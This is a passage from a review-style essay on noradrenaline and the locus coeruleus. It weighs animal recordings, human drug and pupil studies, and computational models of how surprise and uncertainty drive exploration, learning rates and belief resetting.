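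It is unclear how the rat results fit with the mouse results. Su and colleagues found that single LC cells tend to supply neighbouring areas of cortex, and the prelimbic and orbitofrontal regions are both frontal, so it would be slightly odd if one received a reward error and the other an estimate of volatility. Species, task or timescale might explain the difference, or both laboratories might be seeing a signal that rises with unexpected reward and describing it with different models. Measuring both regions in the same animals would help. So far, the orbitofrontal work is evidence of a change signal in one pathway, but it does not show that the rest of the brain receives that signal.

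### One burst before the action, another after the outcome

In *Spatiotemporal dynamics of noradrenaline during learned behaviour*, Breton-Provencher, Drummond and colleagues (2022) used punishment as well as reward. Their mice heard one of two tones and could respond by pushing a lever. Pushing it after a high "go" tone earned water, while pushing it after a low "no-go" tone brought a puff of air. The researchers varied the tones from faint to clear to change how sure a mouse was of what it had heard.

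They recorded 45 identified noradrenaline neurons in nine mice and found two peaks of firing. The first came just before the lever press and was missing when a mouse heard a tone and did nothing, so the tone alone did not cause it. *Pharmacological and pupillary evidence for the noradrenergic contribution to reinforcement learning* likewise describes bursts as more closely linked to an animal's response than to the stimulus. Some of the firing that Su and colleagues saw after their go cue may therefore be linked to the lick that followed.

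The second peak came after the outcome and looks much more like a surprise signal. Water produced a larger response after a faint go tone, when the mouse had less reason to expect it, than after a clear one. The air puff produced an even larger response, regardless of how loud the no-go tone had been. Breton-Provencher and colleagues suggest this is because a mouse pushes the lever only when it expects water, so every puff is unexpected.

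An air puff is also unpleasant, and unpleasant events strongly excite the LC. To check whether this explained the response, the researchers sometimes gave mice water for correctly holding still, which normally went unrewarded. The neurons fired about as much for this unexpected water as for the puff. The unsigned measures predict this strong response to both good and bad surprises. However, the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate surprise from unpleasantness in the response to the puff itself.

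That leaves an apparent conflict with the signed errors in Su and colleagues' mice. The explanation may be that the bad outcomes differed in kind. A puff of air is a sudden event felt on the face, whereas a missing drop of water is only an absence. LC neurons might respond to unexpected events, good or bad, but much less when an expected event doesn't happen. If so, their activity would be a good signal that a slot machine has started paying out but a poor signal that one has stopped.

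The lever task also provides mixed evidence that the signal is global, since only the response to punishment resembles a broadcast. All ten neurons that the researchers could test responded to the puff, while only 16 of 27 responded to reward. In imaging of 65 neurons from three more mice, most cells likewise responded to punishment, while press and reward responses varied between groups of cells. The press signal was stronger in axons reaching the motor cortex than in those reaching the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex.

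Breton-Provencher and colleagues also silenced the LC with light. When they silenced it throughout a trial, mice pressed less often after faint tones of either kind, so they guessed less but were no worse at telling the tones apart. Mice normally detect more go tones on the trial after a punishment, and silencing the LC only during the puff removed this improvement.

After free water, by contrast, mice made more false alarms on the next trial, and silencing the LC removed that effect too. Bursts of similar size thus contributed to both a helpful adjustment and an unhelpful one. This fits the idea that noradrenaline marks an event as worth learning from, while other signals determine what the brain learns.

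Silencing LC axons in only the motor cortex or only the prefrontal cortex did not abolish the improvement after a puff. The researchers infer that several regions use the signal together, so losing it in one has little effect. The result could also mean that the light reached too few axons. Some behaviour does depend on local noradrenaline, since Kabanova and colleagues increased perseveration by lowering it in the anterior cingulate cortex.

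The main limitation of this task as a test of the theory of unexpected uncertainty is that the rule never changed; the high tone always meant "go". The bursts marked surprising outcomes within a familiar context, so they are closer to the interrupt that Yu and Dayan proposed in 2006 than to their slower signal of doubt about the context. A slower signal might have appeared in tonic firing, but Breton-Provencher and colleagues found no relationship between tonic activity and performance.

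### The first rule change in a maze

Xiang, Harel and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral correlates of activity of optogenetically identified locus coeruleus noradrenergic neurons*, trained rats in a T-shaped maze with a screen behind each arm, then changed the rule for finding the reward. At first the reward, a drop of liquid, was always on the side of the lit screen. Once a rat had chosen correctly on at least 18 of its last 20 runs, the researchers began rewarding one fixed side, whichever screen was lit.

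In all three rats that had learned the first rule, LC neurons began to fire more in the half second after a screen lit up, while the rats were still following the screens. The neurons apparently detected that something was wrong before the rats changed their behavior, as the three-step chain requires. Xiang and colleagues also describe earlier conditioning experiments in which LC neurons responded to a changed reward contingency after as little as one informative trial, well before prefrontal neurons did.

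Nineteen of the 30 recording sessions included at least one rule change, but the LC neurons increased their firing to the screens only in the session with a rat's first change. This could fit a surprise signal, because a rat that has already seen the rules change has less reason to be surprised when they change again. But the rats still had to find the new rule after each later change. If the LC response fades after a single session, it is unlikely to be what lets experienced animals adapt.

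The maze study's result also seems to conflict with the orbitofrontal recordings, where noradrenaline tracked volatility in a reversal task. The maze study measured firing after a cue, while the rat studies in Bordeaux measured noradrenaline in one target area, so they may have detected different signals.

LC firing in the maze also rose with the rats' acceleration, starting about 35 milliseconds before it. Xiang and colleagues interpret this as the mobilisation of effort. A rat that starts missing rewards may run differently, and its LC neurons could then fire more without representing anything about rules. The experiment supports an LC response to a first contingency change, but it included only three rats, with light-based identification of the neurons in just one, and can't establish what the response means.

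### Blocking noradrenaline in people

Researchers generally can't record single LC neurons in healthy people, so they give drugs or measure something that noradrenaline influences. In *Pharmacological Fingerprints of Contextual Uncertainty* (2016), Marshall, Mathys and colleagues gave 128 volunteers a placebo or one of three drugs and analysed data from 124. The drugs were prazosin, which blocks alpha-1 noradrenaline receptors; biperiden, which blocks one type of acetylcholine receptor; and haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors.

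The volunteers saw one of four images at a time and pressed the matching button as fast as they could. A hidden rule determined how likely each image was to follow the one before it, and the rule changed every 50 trials over 1,200 trials. People who had learned the current rule could prepare for the next image and respond faster, so the researchers used reaction times as a running measure of what each person expected.

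They interpreted these times with a hierarchical Bayesian model that learns at three levels: which image appears, how likely each image is to follow another, and how quickly those likelihoods change. The third level estimates volatility, and a higher estimate makes the second level learn faster. Each person has a parameter ϑ, which determines how readily they revise their volatility estimate, and a parameter ω, which sets how fast they learn the likelihoods in general.

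Prazosin raised ϑ and left ω unchanged. The difference from placebo was moderate, at 0.56 standard deviations, and was not significant after correction for the three drug comparisons (uncorrected p = 0.037). It was significant after correction when the researchers left body weight out of the analysis, and a permutation test also detected it. The evidence is fragile because the result depends on the choice of analysis, and Marshall and colleagues ask readers to interpret it conservatively.

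The direction of the effect is also puzzling. In Yu and Dayan's simulations, a learner with too little noradrenaline held on to its old belief, but the volunteers on prazosin revised their volatility estimates faster. Marshall and colleagues suggest that noradrenaline normally stabilises the estimate and stops it from falling back too soon after a change. They also speculate that prazosin suppressed tonic firing and so allowed stronger phasic responses. The result does little to confirm the theory, because it can be explained either by the drug removing a useful influence of noradrenaline, as in the first account, or by the drug enhancing one, as in the second.

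The effect was not specific to noradrenaline, because biperiden raised ϑ by more (0.79 standard deviations). Biperiden also lowered ω, so people learned the likelihoods more slowly. Marshall and colleagues argue that this slow learning within a context made ordinary misses look like changes of context, which resembles Yu and Dayan's simulation with ACh halved. The study gives some support to the idea that the two chemicals interact, but less to the idea that noradrenaline alone signals uncertainty about the context. Because the drugs act throughout the body, the study also can't show whether different parts of the brain receive different signals.

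### What pupils can show

Pupil size can be tracked from moment to moment without giving people a drug. The pupil widens with arousal, and researchers have linked changes in its size to LC activity. In *How uncertain are you?*, Pajkossy, Gesztesi and Racsmány (2023) measured pupil size while people guessed which hand of a cartoon figure held a stone. The figure preferred one hand and occasionally switched its preference without warning. In the first experiment, with 26 participants, the preferred hand held the stone on 75 per cent of trials. In the second, 37 participants played one block at 85 per cent and another at 65 per cent.

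These percentages set the expected uncertainty. If someone knows that the figure favours one hand, each loss on that hand multiplies the odds of a reversal by 5.7 when the figure uses it 85 per cent of the time, but by only 1.9 when it uses it 65 per cent of the time. Losses in the noisier 65 per cent block should therefore be much less alarming.

Pajkossy and colleagues used a Bayesian model to estimate two quantities after each outcome. One was the probability that the preferred hand was no longer the one the participant had chosen, which is close to Yu and Dayan's definition of NE. The other was the participant's uncertainty about which hand was preferred, measured as entropy. Most tasks can't separate the two, because a learner who thinks the rule has probably changed doesn't know the new one. This task can, because there are only two hands, so if the preferred hand has changed, it must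 now be the other one. A 50 per cent chance of a change gives the maximum uncertainty of 1 bit, while a 95 per cent chance gives only 0.29 bits.

Each quantity predicted wider pupils even after the researchers controlled for the other. So the pupil responds both to the probability of a change and to uncertainty about the answer. In the 65 per cent condition, neither effect appeared until two seconds after the feedback, while in the other two conditions both were present throughout. That delay fits the theory's claim that a noisy environment makes changes harder to detect.

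The result for actual reversals was weaker. Pajkossy and colleagues compared pupil size in the two trials before each reversal with the two after it and found that pupils widened only in the first experiment, where a reversal came after eight correct choices in a row and participants were presumably confident. The second experiment had about six reversals per block, which may have been too few to detect an effect. Pupils also widened more after losses, and losses raised both of the model's estimates. The published regressions included the estimates and the pupil's starting size but not whether the participant had just lost, so some of the apparent response to uncertainty could be a response to losing.

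Even a perfect correlation would leave the source of the signal in doubt, because mental effort, emotion and activity in the acetylcholine system also widen the pupil. The acetylcholine effect is a particular problem here, because a measure that responds to both noradrenaline and acetylcholine can't show that the brain uses them for two different kinds of uncertainty.

The LC influences pupil size, and Breton-Provencher and colleagues used pupil constriction in mice to confirm that their silencing of LC neurons had worked. But the amount of constriction did not predict how much a mouse's behaviour changed, so pupil size was a poor guide to noradrenaline's role in the task. Pupil size is also a single number, so it cannot separate the signals of different LC neurons. If dorsal neurons carried a reward error to the frontal cortex while ventral ones fired faster before an ignored cue, an experimenter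 watching the pupil would still see what looked like one global signal.

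## From surprise to more varied choices

A surprise signal can help an animal only if it changes the animal's behavior. In the third step of the chain, noradrenaline changes one of the learner's settings. The best-known candidate for this setting is the inverse temperature β. A lower β makes choices more random, so the agent tries the neglected slot machine sooner after a swap.

### One chemical for each setting

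Kenji Doya came to this idea from a problem in robotics. Learning programs work well only with suitable settings, which experts in the 1990s usually found by trial and error. Even simple animals adjust to new conditions without help. In *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion*, Doya (1999) proposed that neuromodulators adjust the brain's own learning settings. He suggested that dopamine carries the learning signal itself, serotonin sets how far into the future rewards count, acetylcholine sets the learning rate α, and noradrenaline sets β. His 2002 paper *Metalearning and Neuromodulation* developed the proposal.

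The scheme also needs a rule for when β should change. Programmers often raise β gradually, so that an agent samples widely at first and settles on the best option later. *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, from Doya's institute, OIST, calls this annealing. A fixed schedule does badly if the world changes late, because by then β is high and the agent rarely tries other options. Ishii, Yoshida and Yoshimoto avoided this in a 2002 maze-solving agent, which set the randomness of its choices partly by whether it detected a change in its environment.

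### What a lower β achieves

Suppose the agent's value estimates stay fixed at 0.8 for one machine and 0.2 for the other. Under the softmax rule, the agent picks the lower-valued machine with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.6β)), which is about once in 400 plays at β = 10, once in 21 at β = 5 and once in 3 at β = 1.

In practice, the agent's estimate for the old favourite falls after a swap, so the gap between the two machines narrows even if β never changes. The table shows how long the agent takes to try the neglected machine in each case, assuming a learning rate of 0.1 and that the estimate follows its average path.

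| β | Average plays until first try, estimates fixed | Average plays until first try, old estimate falling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 404 | 13 |
| 5 | 21 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

At β = 10, ordinary learning cuts the wait from about 400 plays to 13. Dropping β to 1 would shorten it by another ten, a much smaller gain than the fixed-value figures suggest. After a false alarm, making ten plays at β = 1 instead of β = 5 loses the agent nearly two rewards.

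Extra randomness matters more when the favourite machine gets worse but still looks better than the agent's outdated estimate of the other machine. Suppose the favourite drops from 0.8 to 0.4 while the other rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The agent's estimate of the favourite settles at 0.4, still above the 0.2 it remembers for the other. An agent that always chose the higher estimate would never switch to the better machine. An agent with β = 10 would try the better machine about once in eight plays, and one with β = 5 about once in four.

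A surprise-driven β does not help if the favourite keeps paying out at 80 per cent while the neglected machine improves to 95. The agent sees nothing unexpected, so the signal never rises. It can discover the improvement only if it keeps sampling the neglected machine when nothing surprises it.

### Bursts for the task, background firing for leaving it

The most influential account of when choices should become more random is adaptive gain theory, which Aston-Jones and Cohen (2005), in *An Integrative Theory of Locus Coeruleus-Norepinephrine Function*, built largely on recordings from monkeys. It concerns gain, which they represent with the formula

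activation = 1 / (1 + exp(−gain × input))

At a gain of 1, inputs of +1 and −1 give activations of 0.73 and 0.27. At a gain of 3, they give 0.95 and 0.05, so the unit behaves more like a switch.

In one task, monkeys released a lever when they saw a target, which appeared on 20 per cent of trials, and held it when they saw a similar distractor. Neurons in the locus coeruleus (LC) began to fire about 100 milliseconds after a target appeared and about 200 milliseconds before the monkey let go. LC spikes take 60 to 70 milliseconds to reach the frontal cortex, so the noradrenaline they release could arrive in time to affect the movement. Aston-Jones and Cohen propose that a burst raises gain just after the brain has reached a decision, which lets the winning signal drive the response quickly. In this phasic mode, the animal exploits its current task by performing it well.

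In the tonic mode, background firing is high and bursts are weak or absent. Gain then stays high even when there is nothing to respond to, so distractors and random fluctuations can also trigger actions. This makes the animal worse at its current task, but Aston-Jones and Cohen argue that it helps when the task is no longer rewarding, because the animal becomes more likely to do something else and find a new source of reward.

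The theory also needs something to choose the mode. Aston-Jones and Cohen suggest that the orbitofrontal cortex tracks rewards, that the anterior cingulate cortex tracks costs such as errors and conflict, and that both send the LC an assessment of how worthwhile the task is. They combine a short-term average, over seconds, with a long-term one, over minutes:

engagement = [1 − L(short-term utility)] × L(long-term utility)

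L is the same S-shaped function as above, with a gain of 1. High engagement favours the phasic mode. If long-term utility is 2 and short-term utility falls to −2, engagement is 0.78, so a brief lapse makes the animal concentrate harder. If both fall to −2, engagement drops to 0.10 and the animal starts looking for alternatives.

Oddly, the formula also gives an engagement of 0.10 when both utilities are 2, so steady success and steady failure produce the same mode. Aston-Jones and Cohen offered the equation as one simple possibility and acknowledged that nobody had yet formalized the exploratory half of the theory.

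Their best evidence for that half is a reversal experiment in which the target and distractor swapped roles. Bursts to the old target faded, and background firing rose and stayed high until bursts to the new target appeared. These new bursts came before the monkeys' behaviour had fully changed. This timing fits a signal that loosens an old habit. But the monkeys were also losing juice and making errors during this period, and either could have aroused them without helping them to explore.

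A second experiment used pupil size as a proxy for LC activity. Participants judged tones for rewards that grew with difficulty, and before each trial they could press a button to return to easy tones. Baseline pupil size rose as the task stopped being worthwhile and was largest when they pressed the button. On average, they pressed it at the best moment to leave, so the experiment provides little evidence that noradrenaline makes choices random.

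Drug infusions into the LC provided some early causal evidence. In one unusually distractible monkey, clonidine lowered background firing, strengthened bursts of firing and reduced errors. Pilocarpine raised background firing in other monkeys and made them worse at the task. These results support the claim that high tonic activity disrupts performance, but the monkeys had no better alternative to discover in this experiment.

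### Why the sign is uncertain

In Doya's mapping, more noradrenaline means a higher β and less random choice. In adaptive gain theory, a high background level means more random choice. The OIST chapter gives both versions, linking phasic activity (bursts) to choosing the best response and tonic activity (the background level) to trying worse ones. A prediction about "more noradrenaline" is therefore too imprecise to test, because it could refer to larger bursts or to a higher background level.

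The disagreement also depends on where noise enters the decision. The softmax rule is equivalent to multiplying each estimated value by β, adding random noise of a fixed size and choosing the option with the highest total. If gain acts only on the values, raising it means the better option is chosen more often. If the noise is already part of the signal, raising the gain amplifies the values and the noise together. The ranking of the options stays the same, but more weak and accidental signals become strong enough to trigger a response. A well-timed burst resembles the first case because the signal for the chosen action already stands well above the noise, while constantly high gain resembles the second.

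In Breton-Provencher and colleagues' lever-pressing task, mice guessed less but were no less accurate when the LC was silenced, which fits this second case fairly well. A lower gain would have this effect if it stopped weak signals from triggering presses.

Performance also follows an inverted U as tonic firing increases. Aston-Jones and Cohen describe animals as drowsy when tonic firing is very low, accurate when it is moderate and distractible when it is high. Raising noradrenaline should therefore make choices less random in a sleepy animal but more random in an alert one.

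### A network that loosens after a reversal

*An exploration-exploitation model based on norepinepherine and dopamine activity* (McClure, Gilzenrat and Cohen, 2005) turned part of the theory into a working model. The model performs a version of the monkeys' reversal task, in which the reward is 1 for responding to the target, −0.1 for responding to the distractor, and 0 for doing nothing. Two input units, one for each stimulus, feed two units that accumulate evidence, and these feed two response units. The model responds when a response unit's output crosses a threshold.

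McClure and colleagues first ran the model with dopamine alone. A reward prediction error strengthened or weakened the connections behind each response. After a reversal, the old response weakened, but the model could find the new target only when noise pushed the other response unit over the threshold. This happened soon with a low threshold, but the model kept responding to distractors, whereas a high threshold led to few errors but slow adaptation. An agent with a fixed β has the same trade-off.

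They then added an LC. After every trial, the model measures the conflict between the two response units, which is high when both were active together. It keeps two running averages of this conflict. The latest trial makes up 20 per cent of the short-term average, K_S, and 5 per cent of the long-term one, K_L, so the influence of a single trial halves in about 3 trials in the first and about 14 in the second. The model also keeps a running reward rate, R, and combines all three into a number C that sets the mode of the LC:

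C = σ(K_S) × [1 − σ(K_L)] × σ(R), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−6x))

A higher C pushes the LC towards phasic firing, and a lower C towards tonic firing. LC output in turn sets the gain of the accumulating and response units.

Suppose the model has mastered the task, with both conflict averages at 0.1 and a reward rate of 0.5, the most it can earn when half the stimuli are targets. C is then 0.22. One trial with the maximum conflict of 1 raises C slightly, to 0.24, if the reward rate doesn't change, so an isolated lapse makes the model a little more focused. If conflict persists until both averages reach 0.5 and the reward rate falls to zero, C drops to 0.02. The LC's background output then rises, gain increases across the network, and noise is more likely to trigger the response the model has been neglecting. C recovers once rewards return and conflict fades.

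When the threshold was high, the model with an LC discovered the new target much faster than the one without. Adding the LC made almost no difference when the threshold was low enough for noise alone to cross it often. McClure and colleagues point out that monkeys also combined high accuracy with fast adaptation, but they compared the model with the animals only qualitatively.

The model also doesn't explicitly represent rule changes. Conflict rises whenever two responses are about equally attractive, which can happen in a stable task with two good options. The reward rate partly guards against this, but McClure and colleagues had fitted the settings to a particular range of rewards and acknowledge that other tasks might need different ones. They also acknowledge that the model doesn't explore intelligently. Abandoning the old response leaves only one alternative when there are two responses,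 but with 20, random choice would waste many trials on options the agent already knew were poor.

### When noise fails to break a habit

Carrere and Alexandre (2016), in *A System-Level Model of Noradrenergic Function*, ran into another problem when they tried to add adaptive gain to a larger network, which has separate parts for perceiving a stimulus, valuing it and acting on it, with learned connections between them. Raising the gain of the sensory units made new stimuli more active, as the theory requires. But noise in perception did not guarantee varied behaviour, because the connections for the old stimulus could be so strong that the network still performed its habitual action.

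Carrere and Alexandre's solution was to weaken the habit directly. The LC sends few projections to the striatum, but they cite evidence that noradrenaline does reach and inhibit one part of it, the shell of the nucleus accumbens, which helps to evaluate stimuli. In their model, noradrenaline weakens signals from the cortex to the shell by at most half, so learned values have less influence on the next action. It also raises gain in the cortex, as in earlier models.

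Noradrenaline in this model depends on the difference between the average reward over the last 3 trials and the average over the last 30. After a long run of wins, a single loss makes the difference 0.3, which cuts the input to the shell to 76 per cent of its normal strength. Three losses in a row cut it to the minimum of 50 per cent. Because the signal depends only on the size of the difference, not its direction, it also rises when rewards suddenly improve, which would weaken the network's habits just as they started to bring more reward.

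Carrere and Alexandre tested the model on 40 trials in which one stimulus was rewarded, then 40 in which the other was, and repeated this 100 times. Networks with noradrenaline learned the reversal faster than those without it, and took longer to decide in the first few trials after the change. The researchers had to raise the learning rate of the part that estimates value from 0.025 to 0.2 to get any benefit from exploration, because a network that tries new options but learns slowly gains little from them.

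The main comparison removed both effects of noradrenaline at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the shell. Carrere and Alexandre mention a further simulation in which noradrenaline acted only in the shell and the network still explored, though it made decisions more slowly. That supports their argument that cortical gain is unnecessary in this task. It doesn't show that real animals use the shell this way, which they propose testing by blocking noradrenaline there.

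### Random and directed exploration

All these models explore randomly, by making choices noisier. An agent can also deliberately choose an option because it knows little about it. Researchers call this directed exploration and usually model it by adding an information bonus to the value of uncertain options. If someone has played one slot machine 100 times and another once, directed exploration favours the second machine. Random exploration weakens the preference for whichever machine looks better.

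Warren, Wilson and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*, used a gambling game called the Horizon Task to separate the two kinds of exploration. The game dictates a player's first four choices between two options, which controls how much the player knows about each. The player then has 1, 6 or 11 free choices. Information is useful only if the player has later choices to apply it to, so any difference in the first free choice between shorter and longer games reflects exploration. A shift towards the less familiar option indicates directed exploration, while a choice that depends less on the difference in expected reward indicates random exploration. People do more of both when they have more choices ahead of them.

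Random exploration comes in two forms. Under the softmax rule, an agent explores mostly among options that look nearly as good as the best. With β = 5, it picks the worse of two options 27 per cent of the time when their values differ by 0.2, but only 5 per cent of the time when they differ by 0.6. Under the epsilon-greedy rule with ε = 0.1, it picks the worse option 5 per cent of the time in both cases. Epsilon-greedy takes less computation but wastes more choices on much worse options.

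### Changing noradrenaline in rodents

The clearest causal evidence that noradrenaline makes choices more random comes from an experiment by Tervo and colleagues (2014), which Warren and colleagues describe. Rodents played against computer opponents that tried to predict their next choice from their past ones. The animals found winning patterns against weak opponents, but gave up on patterns and chose more or less at random against strong ones. Increasing noradrenaline release in the anterior cingulate cortex made it easier for them to switch to random choices, and suppressing it made it harder.

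This result supports the tonic version of the theory and identifies a place where the signal could act. However, the animals' best strategy against a strong opponent was to be unpredictable. They were not sampling a neglected option to find out whether it had improved, so it remains unclear whether the same mechanism helps after contingencies change.

The results from Kabanova and colleagues are partly consistent with this. Lowering noradrenaline in the same region made the rats perseverate, but changing LC activity did not affect how fast they learned the new locations, and neither did inactivating the anterior cingulate cortex altogether. More varied choices and faster learning may therefore be separate effects, though the researchers caution that their method may have reached too few LC neurons.

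Warren and colleagues also cite work by Kane and colleagues, who found that increasing tonic LC activity in foraging animals made them disengage more from what they were doing. This result is closer to what Aston-Jones and Cohen predicted.

### Drugs that block noradrenaline in people

In *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* (2021), Dubois, Habicht and colleagues gave each of 60 volunteers a placebo, a dopamine blocker or 40 milligrams of propranolol, which blocks beta noradrenaline receptors. The volunteers chose which of three trees on a screen to pick apples from, and had either one pick or six. They saw sample apples from most of the trees, but one kind of tree had no samples, and another kind was clearly worse than the rest. Each set of trees appeared twice so that the researchers could measure how consistently the volunteers chose.

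People on propranolol picked the poor tree 0.65 standard deviations less often than people on placebo, and chose more consistently when they saw the same trees again. Their fitted ε was also 0.71 standard deviations lower. Their interest in unfamiliar trees did not change, and the dopamine blocker had no detectable effect on any of these measures. Dubois and colleagues conclude that noradrenaline promotes value-free random exploration.

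The size and specificity of the effect make this the best human evidence for the theory, but it is unclear whether the drug reduced exploration or just noise. Participants chose the poor tree more often when they had six picks than when they had one, which suggests that some of these choices were exploratory. If propranolol acted on exploration specifically, it should have made the most difference with six picks. But its effect on both ε and choices of the poor tree did not differ reliably between the two conditions. Dubois and colleagues argue that choices of the poor tree were not simple mistakes, partly because they were no faster or slower than other choices.

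They also attribute the effect to phasic bursts of noradrenaline, which they describe as a reset that makes the brain ignore what it has learned. In adaptive gain theory, these bursts instead support exploitation. Propranolol can't show which account is right, because it blocks the receptors regardless of how the noradrenaline was released.

*Disentangling the roles of dopamine and noradrenaline in the exploration-exploitation tradeoff* (Cremer, Kalbe and colleagues, 2022) reports a second experiment with the same dose, in which 69 volunteers harvested apple trees that yielded less each time and decided when to walk to the next one. Those on propranolol tended to use information about value less. If noradrenaline makes people ignore value, blocking it should have made them use value more, as it seemed to in the experiment by Dubois and colleagues. Cremer and colleagues still interpret their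 result as evidence that noradrenaline plays a role in random exploration, but the direction of that role differs between the two experiments. The tasks may explain the difference, since deciding when to leave a declining tree requires keeping track of what the surroundings offer, while Dubois and colleagues kept all the relevant information on the screen.

### Drugs that raise noradrenaline in people

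Under the tonic version of the theory, more noradrenaline should produce more exploration. Jepma (2011), in *Arousal, exploration and the locus coeruleus-norepinephrine system*, reports a study that tested this with reboxetine, a drug that slows the removal of noradrenaline after its release. An earlier pupil study by Jepma and Nieuwenhuis had looked promising because people's pupils were wider before exploratory choices in a gambling game with four options. But reboxetine did not increase exploration in this kind of game or disengagement from a task that was becoming less rewarding. Warren and colleagues note that the drug did have measurable effects on the nervous system.

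Warren and colleagues then gave 22 people atomoxetine, which works in a similar way, on one occasion and a placebo on another. They predicted that the drug would increase random exploration and leave directed exploration unchanged. Directed exploration did not change, but random exploration fell. When players knew one option better than the other, having six free choices instead of one raised their decision noise by 4.6 units on placebo but only 1.4 on atomoxetine.

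The result is less clear than that comparison suggests. When players knew both options equally well, the same increase was slightly larger on the drug, at 2.8 units against 2.2. Part of the overall effect also arose because atomoxetine tended to increase noise when players had one free choice, the baseline for measuring exploration. The experiment had 22 participants and the effect varied between conditions, so it is better evidence against a simple increase in randomness than for a decrease.

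Warren and colleagues suggest three explanations. The drug may have moved people along the inverted U from too little noradrenaline to a better level, it may have acted through other neuromodulators, or it may have strengthened bursts more than background activity. Each is plausible, but together they make the theory compatible with an increase, a decrease or no change. A decisive test would have to measure both burst and background LC activity while changing one of them, which a pill cannot do.

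Jepma also tested five patients with a rare genetic disorder that leaves them without noradrenaline. They performed largely normally on a broad set of cognitive tests, even when off the medication that restores it. Jepma suggests that other neuromodulators had taken over its role, and the disorder is lifelong, so there was plenty of time for this to happen. The tests did not focus on exploration, but the finding makes it less likely that flexible behaviour in general depends on noradrenaline alone.

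Choices can also become more varied without any change in β. People tend to repeat or avoid their recent choices regardless of reward, and *Catecholamines reduce choice history biases in perceptual decision making* reports that atomoxetine weakens this habit in a visual task. If a model has no term for repetition, a change in the habit could appear as a change in the randomness of choice.

Pupil measurements raise a related doubt about what the signal is for. In the experiments in *Explore or reset?*, people chose when to take a break from mental work and when to return to it. Their pupils widened briefly at switches in both directions. Returning to a familiar task is not exploration in the sense used in adaptive gain theory, so the brief widening may accompany any switch between activities.

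## Resetting beliefs instead of adding randomness

The same evidence could instead mean that noradrenaline helps an animal drop an outdated model of its situation. The animal's choices may then vary more because it no longer has a strong reason to prefer any of them, even though its inverse temperature β hasn't changed.

Bouret and Sara (2005), in *Network reset*, took the idea from crustaceans, in which neuromodulators can abruptly interrupt a network of neurons and reorganise them into a new network that drives different behaviour. They proposed that bursts of LC firing act similarly in mammals. A burst that coincides with a mental shift would break up the current pattern of activity in the LC's target regions, allowing one better suited to the new situation to form.

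Clewett and colleagues have since applied the idea to human memory. In *Locus coeruleus activation "resets" hippocampal event representations and separates adjacent memories* (2025), they link LC activation to a change in how the hippocampus represents the current event, which helps keep neighbouring memories apart, though separating memories is quite different from learning a new rule.

Bouret and Sara's proposal also doesn't specify what happens to the old belief. The brain could overwrite it, set it aside or let it fade, and researchers have modeled all three possibilities.

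### A learning rate that jumps after a change

Overwriting needs only the error-correcting formula from the slot machines, with a learning rate that varies from trial to trial. Jepma, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Noradrenergic and Cholinergic Modulation of Belief Updating*, describe such a model for a task in which people predict where on a line from 0 to 300 the next missile will land. The missiles scatter around a hidden aiming point, which jumps to a random new place on about 9 per cent of trials. People see where each missile lands whatever they predicted, so they never have to explore. The model's learning rate is

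α = Ω + (1 − Ω)τ

Here Ω is the Bayes-factor surprise converted into the probability that the aiming point has just jumped. The remaining uncertainty, τ, is the share of the learner's uncertainty about the next missile that comes from not knowing the aiming point exactly, rather than from ordinary scatter. If the point has jumped, the old prediction is no longer useful, and the learner should move its prediction all the way to the new outcome. Otherwise it should move its prediction only the fraction τ of the way. The formula averages these two updates, weighted by the probability of each case.

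When τ is 0.1, the learning rate is 0.145 if Ω is 0.05 and 0.55 if Ω is 0.5. If the missiles scatter with a standard deviation of 10, a miss of 20 units produces the lower Ω and a miss of about 32.5 units produces the higher one. The learner moves its prediction by about 3 units after the smaller miss and about 18 after the larger, so a miss about 1.6 times as large moves the prediction about six times as far. If the standard deviation is 25, the larger miss implies only a 4 per cent chance of a jump, and the learner moves its prediction by less than 5 units.

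When the learner is certain that a jump has happened, α is 1. If nothing surprising follows, α falls to 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4. These values make the prediction an average of every outcome since the jump, so the learner discards its earlier beliefs without making any random choices.

People do something similar. In *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* (Jepma, Murphy and colleagues, 2016), 30 people had an average learning rate of 0.78 after obvious jumps, compared with the model's 0.87. After small jumps they overreacted, with a rate of 0.48 compared with the model's 0.26. This may be because they behaved as if the aiming point jumped on about 31 per cent of trials, when it actually jumped on 8 per cent.

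The same experiment recorded the P3, a wave in the brain's electrical activity that peaks a few hundred milliseconds after an outcome. Researchers link it to bursts of noradrenaline in the cortex. Larger P3s predicted higher learning rates, even for errors of the same size. But the P3 accounted for only part of the effect of errors on learning, and dopamine and acetylcholine also influence the P3.

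Atomoxetine, which raises noradrenaline, did not change the average learning rate. After jumps, it raised the rate in people who had learned slowly on placebo and lowered it in people who had learned fast. Extreme scores tend to move towards the average on a second measurement, which could produce the same pattern without any drug effect. To test this, Jepma and colleagues shuffled the drug and placebo labels. A pattern as strong appeared in 4 per cent of shuffles for small jumps and 7 per cent for obvious ones, so the evidence for a drug effect is only suggestive.

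The 2018 experiment, with 17 people, used clonidine to lower noradrenaline. The effect again depended on each person's baseline, as did the effect of scopolamine, which blocks acetylcholine receptors. The drug results therefore suggest that noradrenaline may help set the learning rate, but that acetylcholine may too.

### Storing a surprise in a separate context

A surprising outcome doesn't always call for more learning. If a gust of wind carries one missile far off course, the best response is to ignore it. Larger P3s accompany more learning when surprises signal lasting changes, but less learning when the surprises are outliers. This is evidence against the idea that the P3 simply reflects the learning rate, because larger P3s would then accompany more learning in both cases.

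Niloufar Razmi and Matthew Nassar addressed this in 2022 with a small neural network that has a fixed learning rate. In its task, a helicopter hidden behind clouds drops bags, and the player moves a bucket to where the next bag should fall. The network's output units represent bucket positions. Its input units form a ring and receive no sensory information. The active cluster of input units represents the current context, which is roughly the period since the helicopter last moved. Each bag strengthens the connections from the active cluster to the output units for the place where it fell.

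Surprise moves the activity to another part of the ring. Suppose the network has learned to put its bucket at 100, and a bag falls at 200. The surprise activates a fresh cluster, and the network links that cluster to 200, while the connections from the old cluster still point to 100. What happens next depends on the kind of surprise:

- If the helicopter has moved, the fresh cluster stays active. It has no earlier associations to compete with the new one, so the next prediction is close to 200 after a single bag.
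- If the bag was an outlier, the network returns to the old cluster before its next prediction and puts the bucket back near 100.

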